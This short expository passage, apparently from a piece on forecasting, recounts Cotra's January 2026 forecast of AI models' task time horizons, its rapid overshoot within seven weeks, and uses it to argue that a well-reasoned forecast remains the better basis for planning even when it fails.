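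A well-founded forecast can also fail. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted what the best model's time horizon would be at the end of the year. At the time, the leading model could do tasks of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and if that trend continued, the year-end figure would be somewhat under 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up recently, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40.

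Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative. A new model had reached about 12 hours, so more than half the doublings she had expected for the whole year had already happened. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, so it may never be clear exactly how far off her forecast was. Someone who guessed 100 hours in January only because it is a round number might turn out to be closer, but it would still have been more sensible at the time to plan by her forecast.
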